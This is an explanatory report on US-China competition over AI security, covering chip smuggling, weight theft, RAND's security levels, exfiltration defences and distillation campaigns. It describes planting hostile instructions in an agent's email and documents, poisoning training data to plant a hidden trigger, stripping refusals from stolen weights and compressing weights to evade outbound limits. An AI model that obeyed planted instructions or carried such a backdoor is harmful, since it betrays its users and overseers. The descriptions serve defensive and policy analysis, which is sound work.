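# Security and Resilience of AI Systems in the Competition Between the United States and China

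## What does it mean to compete on the security of AI?

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Comparisons of the two usually concern what each can build, such as whose models score higher on tests or who owns more computing power. But each country can also steal or copy what the other has built, tamper with it, or cut off something it depends on. Competition over the security of AI covers these harms and each country's defenses against them. It includes ordinary espionage and trade policy, and a fair amount of it also concerns breakdowns that no enemy caused.

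### The AI stack and what an attacker could want from it

An AI product rests on several layers of technology, called the AI stack. The bottom layer consists of specialized chips that do the arithmetic. A country that cannot freely buy the best chips has reason to steal them. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips despite American export controls, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. (Andrew Lohn leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.) An attacker might also want to hide a backdoor in a chip's design or stop deliveries.

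The chips sit in data centers, which need enormous amounts of power. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that American sites are reaching a gigawatt, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. So much equipment in one place attracts spies and saboteurs. Cloud companies also rent out this computing power, so a rival can use advanced chips without smuggling any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this with licensing requirements meant to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of American computing power in data centers outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

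Data also needs protection. Developers train models on it, so anyone who can slip material into the training data can influence the result. Users also give AI systems data once those systems are running, and Lohn argues that this can make expertise easier to steal. Stolen blueprints have always been of limited use, because the knowledge of how to keep a complicated machine working is in the engineers' heads. Lohn's example is the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which is hard to build even from stolen designs and takes decades of experience to keep running. As companies hand work over to AI agents, they write that experience down in a form that software can read and a thief can copy.

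The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary desktop hard drive. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model.

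Most leading American companies keep that file on their own or a cloud provider's servers and let customers send questions through a paid subscription or an API, the interface through which other software reaches the model. These are closed models. Many Chinese developers instead publish the file, and anyone may download, run and modify it. Such open-weight models are often loosely called "open source", although the developer may keep the training data private. Once the file is published, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user who runs the model privately can remove its safeguards.

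For a closed model, the weights are an obvious target. Lohn adds two more targets, the training algorithms and the tacit knowledge of the people who use them. A rival can acquire that knowledge by hiring those people. AI companies with strong models also hold backlogs of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which an intelligence service would want for its own operations.

The top layer of the stack consists of applications such as chatbots, coding tools, and agents that read mail and act on their user's behalf. An attacker may try to take control of an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, runs trials of this attack. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI placed models in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and documents, inserted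 hostile instructions into that material, and counted how often each model carried them out.

### Three aims of security, and resilience

Security engineers have long sorted such harms under three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means keeping information secret, such as the weights of a closed model. If an intruder copies the weights, the owner still has the file and the service runs as before, so the loss may go unnoticed for some time. Even after discovering it, the owner cannot revoke the stolen copy the way it could change a stolen password.

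Integrity means that nobody alters a system without permission. Lohn cites American research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Such a model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. An analyst who relied on it would see a working service and plausible answers, and ordinary tests would probably miss the trigger because the tester does not know which one to try.

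Availability means that the system works when people need it. If a fire or a missile puts a data center out of action, the weights inside may remain secret and unaltered, but nobody can use them there. A government can produce a similar result through legal restrictions on access to computing power, without breaking into anything. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this to become a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power.

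That last case is hard to describe as a failure of security, which is one reason researchers also write about resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly when part of a system is attacked, breaks down or is withdrawn. Security is mostly about preventing the bad event, while resilience is about what happens afterwards, whatever the cause. A well-guarded data center with a single power line, for example, is secure against burglars but not resilient to a power cut. Security software can itself cause a failure, without any attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and led Delta Air Lines to cancel thousands of flights.

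Releasing an open-weight model gives up the confidentiality of its weights, but it also puts copies on servers in many countries, so no single company or government can switch the model off.

### Why governments count this as competition

A lead in AI capability is a lead in time. If an American model were six months ahead of anything in China, someone who copied its weights would erase that lead as soon as the transfer finished. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not have learned how to train the next one, so the theft would bring parity for one generation, which is enough for some purposes. Lohn points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, which the company had not released for general use as of April 2026. A Chinese agency that wanted to know what Mythos could do had no way to try it, and so had a motive to steal it.

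Developers can copy a rival's model without breaking into its systems by using distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If the source is right, the pace of Chinese development depends partly on how well American companies protect the models they sell access to.

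The other half of the argument is about crises. An army or a power company that has reorganized its work around an AI system may no longer have the staff or habits to manage without it. If the system fails in the first week of a conflict, its high scores in peacetime will not help. Lohn thinks the Chinese leadership may fear this especially with foreign technology, since a foreign supplier could cut off access in a crisis or could have built in a trigger to make the system fail.

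### Two different races

Lohn's testimony argues that the United States and China are pursuing different goals in AI, so neither is simply ahead. In Lohn's view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost. They are aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that could replace large parts of the workforce and improve itself, so that a small lead might grow into a runaway one. China's race "is to maximize reach". Its companies give away models that are good enough for many uses and cheap to run, which undercuts the market for American services and weakens the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Chan gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on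 Alibaba's Qwen model.

Other analysts have a similar view. Chan says that China is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines such as robots. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the frontier and China as betting on deployment at scale. It also warns that neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress or constraints, so any account of their aims is partly guesswork. What the Chinese government funds seems to me better evidence of its aims than speeches are.

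(Correction: the last sentence of that paragraph is garbled and should read "What the Chinese government has been willing to pay for is better evidence than its speeches.")

Lohn notes that China itself blocks American AI services. The US commerce secretary also told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it. China apparently accepts shortages for the sake of a domestic industry. The account fits the government better than it fits every company. Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about general intelligence too, and Moonshot and Z.ai would be unlikely to design models with 3 trillion parameters if they wanted only "good enough" AI.

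If Lohn is broadly right, the two countries have different things to protect. The American position depends on keeping weights, training methods and unreleased models secret, and on keeping a few very large data centers running. China has much less to lose from the theft of weights that its companies publish anyway. It needs foreign customers to trust that nobody has tampered with those models, and it needs a supply of chips that the United States cannot interrupt. Chan describes China's effort to build that supply as comparable to the Manhattan Project.

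Washington gradually came to see AI security as a matter of competition. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress in 2018, published a final report with one part on defending the country in the AI era and another on winning the technology competition. The Biden administration leaned toward denying China access to technology, and restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and October 2023. According to JPMorganChase, the Trump administration has put more weight on commercial leadership. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for security vulnerabilities in them, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on AI innovation and security (EO 14409) and a memorandum on AI in the military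 and intelligence agencies (NSPM-11).

### How large the gap is in late 2026

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to seven months. The newest measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, AISI found that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new networks. It concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months. AISI's comparison is between open-weight and closed models, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

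CAISI's figures are similar. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had about the same overall capability as an OpenAI model from December 2025 and about the same hacking skill as an Anthropic model from February. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in cyber capability. These lags are close to the historical pattern. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

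How Chinese models compare with American ones depends on the field and on the test. In July 2026 Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broad ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The same month, British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, as reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but 41.7% against 80.1% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Scores on the mathematics test are so close to the maximum that it is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

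This helps to explain how others can report almost no gap. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had declared the gap "effectively closed" in 2026, with an American lead of 2.7% in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. A small difference in score can still take months to make up. But The Decoder remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, and that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap where the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one.

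Measuring the gap in months also leaves out where Chinese capability comes from. In a forum post of December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide it into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Better American security could shrink only the second part, and there is no good public estimate of its size.

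## Could a leading American model be stolen outright?

A major intelligence service could probably steal a leading American model if it made doing so a priority. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but many security specialists doubt that any AI company could keep out the most capable states today. How much a theft would matter depends on what the thief took.

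### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the product of everything its developer spends on it. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is a small secret that many employees know, and an expert might work it out from the weights.

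Chips are the harder requirement, though the number needed depends on the use. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). One or two dozen advanced chips can hold a model of 2 terabytes, so an intelligence service could use it to search a foreign power company's software for flaws with only a few servers. Offering the same model to a whole economy would require the big data centers that American export controls aim to deny China. Stolen weights are therefore worth more to a spy agency than to a company, at least at first. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, says a thief can get around the shortage by using the big model's answers to train smaller ones that run on fewer chips.

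The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company can monitor what its customers ask and close their accounts, and it trains the model to refuse some requests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with more than 20 specialists, points out that anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with relatively little extra training and without reducing the model's abilities.

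Stolen training methods would stay useful longer than stolen weights, because methods improve every later model while weights go out of date in months. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said methods are also harder to secure, because a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code that an engineer could remember. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect. Many researchers need to know how a model works, but very few need to read the whole file of weights.

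The staff also know things they have never written down, such as which promising ideas failed and how to keep a months-long training run from collapsing. Stolen weights do not supply this knowledge, so a theft would bring parity for only one generation of models. That limit may be weakening, because developers are starting to use models to do AI research. The Cipher Brief's piece argues that unreleased models that can do this work are the most worth stealing. A thief who got one would also gain some of the researchers' skill.

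### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by ability and described the protection needed against each. The resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, are now the common terms for discussing model security. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
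|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as a second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, often against many targets at once | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; a program to catch insiders; two independent layers of defense |
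| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights while in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level of its scale. It says an SL3 or SL4 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, probably with help from the national security agencies.

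The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed mainly about the lowest ones. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

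Strong protection in one place does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Storing the weights at SL4 does little good if a second copy sits on a laptop, and Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own machines.

### Where the companies stand

No leading developer has published an independent rating of its security on RAND's scale. The nearest thing is an informal estimate from May 2025, now 18 months old, by Thiergart, who works with the companies' security teams. Thiergart thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were well below the rest.

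The companies' own commitments fall in roughly the same part of the scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public commitment. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had tightened security around its model Claude Opus 4, partly by limiting outbound traffic from the systems that hold the weights. Its policy at the time expressly excluded protection against states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework goes further on paper because, as Gekker and colleagues report, it calls for protecting the weights of the highest-risk models even while they are in use.

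Customers and governments have little means of checking such promises. The usual way to test a security system is to hire a red team, a group of friendly attackers, but Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial red team can fully imitate the most capable states. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells such tests to AI companies, a conflict of interest they disclose. There is also no agreed procedure for auditing an AI company. A company that claimed SL5 would need a government's help to verify the claim.

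The main effort to reach SL5 is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Thiergart co-leads. It began work in March 2025 and wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding they need it. Those dates fit RAND's guess of about five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of the requirements in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion.

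Thiergart and colleagues propose a private network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. The machines there run only tested and signed software, and nobody may enter alone. This suits a company that uses its best model for internal AI research, the case the proposal chiefly plans for. It works much less well for a company that sells access to its best model, because customers need to reach the model over the internet. A developer could keep its newest model in an enclave and sell access to an older one, but selling access to the newest would require a second copy somewhere less secure.

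Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government. Ordinary security clearances would be a poor substitute, since they are slow and many of the engineers are not American citizens. It is also unclear whether encryption can protect a long-distance link between two enclaves against a state, so the draft has companies move large amounts of data between sites by hand on encrypted drives. That might rule out training one model across several data centers. Few companies will accept these restrictions before they have to. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter by multipliercg, describes the developers' security teams as working toward better protection while trying not to slow development.

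### Keeping the file in the building

The large size of a model's weights helps a defender who limits how fast data can leave the network. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many homes now have, can send them out in about 4.4 hours. If a device at the edge of the network limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 185 days.

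That is a long time to go unnoticed, and the thief would have to use the entire connection throughout, crowding out the company's own traffic. Chinese developers are also only months behind, so a model that took six months to steal might be little better than what they had built by the time it arrived. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware, so that it holds even if the intruder controls every computer inside and no alarm goes off.

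The bandwidth limit also restricts legitimate output. One megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens of plain text each second, enough for some 600 simultaneous chatbot conversations if each produces 50 tokens per second. That could be enough for a research team, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the method works only if the model is far larger than the output that needs to leave, and they suggest ways to send less, such as discarding a model's working notes and sending out only its conclusions. The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive to normal work.

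A thief could also compress the file first. A version one-tenth the size would take under three weeks to transfer instead of six months, and a spy might accept slightly worse answers for the faster transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats this as a serious weakness of limits on outbound data. Such limits don't protect training methods either, because a 10-kilobyte file of code takes less than a tenth of a second to transfer at 1 megabit per second.

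Limiting traffic does not stop an attacker from reading the weights on the machine that holds them. Companies encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a chip must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing tries to protect the weights during this step by running the calculations in a sealed-off part of the processor that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read. Before the owner sends the decryption key, the chip supplies cryptographic proof of which software it is running. RAND's experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was the natural next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use.

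By July 2026 Microsoft was working on this protection with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, according to Gekker and colleagues, who still saw a wide gap between demonstrations and working systems. Most of the effort has gone into protecting models while they answer customers' questions. Training involves equally sensitive material but has received less attention. The protection also depends on dozens of hardware and software parts, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's main processor to help keep intruders out of their memory, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Commercial suppliers also don't promise to stop physical attacks on the chip, which a well-placed spy might carry out.

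Gekker and colleagues therefore propose a more drastic device, which they call a secure weight module. It would hold the weights and do all the calculation inside one tamper-resistant case. The module would take in questions and return answers, but its hardware would have no command for reading the weights. Banks already use similar sealed devices to guard cryptographic keys. The module would contain no operating system or other general-purpose software, so an attacker would have far less to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure.

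Nobody has built such a module for AI models. A bank's device guards a short key and does simple operations, but this one would have to enclose something close to a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop casing that could resist a state, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They also want it to reduce performance by less than about 10%, since companies would be slow to adopt anything that wasted many of their scarce chips. Even a perfect module would still release the model's answers, and a rival could use them to train an imitation, a method called distillation. Cryptographers spent decades working out how to stop a key-guarding device from revealing anything about the key through its replies, and the equivalent research for AI models has hardly begun.

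### The record so far

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. Meta had already been giving the model file to outside researchers, so its leak is weak evidence of how well a company can protect a file it intends to keep private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025, and the best-known incidents of 2026 were not outright model thefts.

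In one case, outsiders used a closed model without taking a copy of it. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* treats the case as a lesson in the risks of using outside suppliers. Because Mythos is skilled at finding software flaws, even temporary use had some value. But the company can cut off that kind of access, while it could not stop outsiders from using a stolen copy of the weights.

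Suppliers were also the weak point in October, when the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal chat messages. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that some of those messages discussed advanced AI models. Cathedral was taking part in a program in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find security flaws.

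Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that they never touched source code, weights or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

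Neither side is neutral. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its model weights kept these attackers from reaching the weights. But the attackers did not spend months trying, and no employee helped them. A spy service might be satisfied with the chat messages, which can reveal what a company is working on and which employees to approach.

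Insiders can do more damage than that. The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. According to Thiergart, he took more than 500 documents about chip design from a company with one of the best reputations for security. Meanwhile, he had been building ties with AI companies in China. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The documents covered the chips and software Google uses to train and run its models, but contained no model weights. They could have helped a Chinese company build better data centers, which would have been useful for longer than any single model.

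The newest insider case remains unproven. An OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, was under arrest by October 9, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recorder in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI staff found it on about September 30, roughly two days after it was installed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. Yildirim reports that the FBI is looking into whether the aim was to pass information to the Saudi government, and China is not the only country with a motive. A microphone cannot pick up a model's weights, but it can pick up plans, research ideas and the names of the people who have access, and none of the protections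 for weights would have stopped it.

### Why no confirmed theft is weak evidence of safety

A long record without known thefts offers limited reassurance, because such thefts don't usually come to light. The owner still has the file after it is copied, and a competent spy service has every reason to keep quiet. RAND describes a secret NSA hacking tool that Chinese state hackers obtained and used for at least four years before anyone found out, and the NSA is far better at security than any AI company.

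Companies do not always tell the public about breaches they know about. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its technology worked. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. A company whose model weights were stolen would have stronger reasons to stay silent, since the news would alarm customers and investors and might prompt the government to intervene.

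There is also some evidence against undetected theft. Terabytes of data are hard to move out of a network unnoticed if the company monitors it. And if Chinese developers had regularly built on stolen copies of the best American models, their own models would probably trail by less than they do. But the second argument applies only to thieves who use what they stole in a product. An intelligence agency could run a stolen model for its own purposes for years without affecting public rankings.

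## How much do Chinese developers gain by training on American models' outputs?

Chinese developers probably save considerable time and computing power by training on the answers of American models. The public evidence does not show that this practice is the core of their work, although the US government maintains that it is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers the best available estimate, though a rough one, that copying answers might let a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computing power. But in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

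### How distillation works

Distillation begins with a list of prompts. A developer that wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs, for example, collects thousands of bugs and sends each one to a stronger model, the teacher. It keeps the good answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if the output includes it, and trains its own model, the student, on the pairs of question and answer. Training adjusts the student's weights a little at a time, making the student more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question. After enough examples, the student can often solve similar problems it has never seen.

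Chinese developers sometimes train on only a small amount of American models' output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of chips because they can reuse the output of one expensive query.

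"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the original technique, described in 2015, a student model learns the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Companies don't reveal those probabilities through an API, so today's distillers train on the text alone. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this practice.

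*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers also using American models to invent practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the work of the model being trained. Grading is useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards its successes. Arithmetic is easy to grade, but judging whether a model has correctly rewritten a large program requires a very capable grader.

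Almost everyone in the industry distills. American companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells customers tools for it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of the development of open models, as LawAI notes. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing ones. The American companies object mainly to how Chinese developers obtain the answers. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so a developer there has to use false accounts or resellers.

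Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives a rival less than stealing the model's weights would. Stolen weights are an exact copy of the model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about. A distiller captures only what appears in the answers it collected, and it needs a decent model of its own to start from and chips to train it. But protections for weights do not stop distillation, because the American company provides the answers to users on purpose. The distiller also ends up with a model it built and knows how to improve. If it publishes the weights, other Chinese developers can learn from that model.

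### What the companies and the White House reported

Three American companies described distillation campaigns against their models in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

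OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' answers automatically and disguised where their requests came from, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not explicitly say who was behind it.

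Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic found would yield 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each contained 10,000 to 25,000. That is a lot for the later stages of training, since a comparable dataset for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model had 20 billion. At the same rates, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. The dataset used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model had an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, so CNAS is wrong about DeepSeek when it says that each company's share would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

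The White House took up the companies' complaint in April 2026, when Kratsios issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised that the government would share information with American companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

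The government used stronger language after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being caught.

### Testing the September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's most detailed accusation, a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

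The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies find distillation useful. CNAS makes the same point, remarking that firms in such a competitive market would be making a strange mistake if they spent so much on something that was not worthwhile. But effort is a poor measure of how much the models improved, and the agencies do not estimate that. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion from distillation can be central only if the models learn something from them that the company could not easily get elsewhere.

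The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out later, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Those eight cannot have contributed to the original R1 or V3.

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The newer American models could have helped train these versions. But the dates are still wrong, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, all after the middle of the year. If the list is right, the campaign lasted at least into the autumn, and only V3.2 could have gained much from Sonnet 4.5's outputs.

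This matters because the original R1 is the model that alarmed Washington. Its closest American counterpart was OpenAI's o1, which is not on the agencies' list for DeepSeek. The case that R1 copied American models' reasoning rests on other evidence, such as OpenAI's accusations and a report that Microsoft researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Oddly, the list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a license that lets anyone build on it.

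None of this clears the companies, because Anthropic's evidence about the accounts is specific and an advisory can get dates wrong and still be right about who was responsible. But the errors make it harder to trust the agencies on the larger claim, for which they published no measurements.

### China's reply

Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation. When American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side called distillation standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to AsiaOne. The Commerce Ministry was harsher in public. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies, which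 it did not name, distill Chinese models.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours weakens that argument, because a developer can quickly add a new model's answers to a training run already under way.

A better argument for the Chinese side is that its companies have clearly invented techniques of their own. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and counts Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown. Fedasiuk credits the companies with this work despite favoring sanctions on those that commit fraud to gain access to American models. Epoch AI adds the example of DeepSeek's GRPO, a training method that scores several attempts at the same problem against one another, so it doesn't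 need a separate model to estimate how good each attempt is. Developers outside China have also adopted GRPO.

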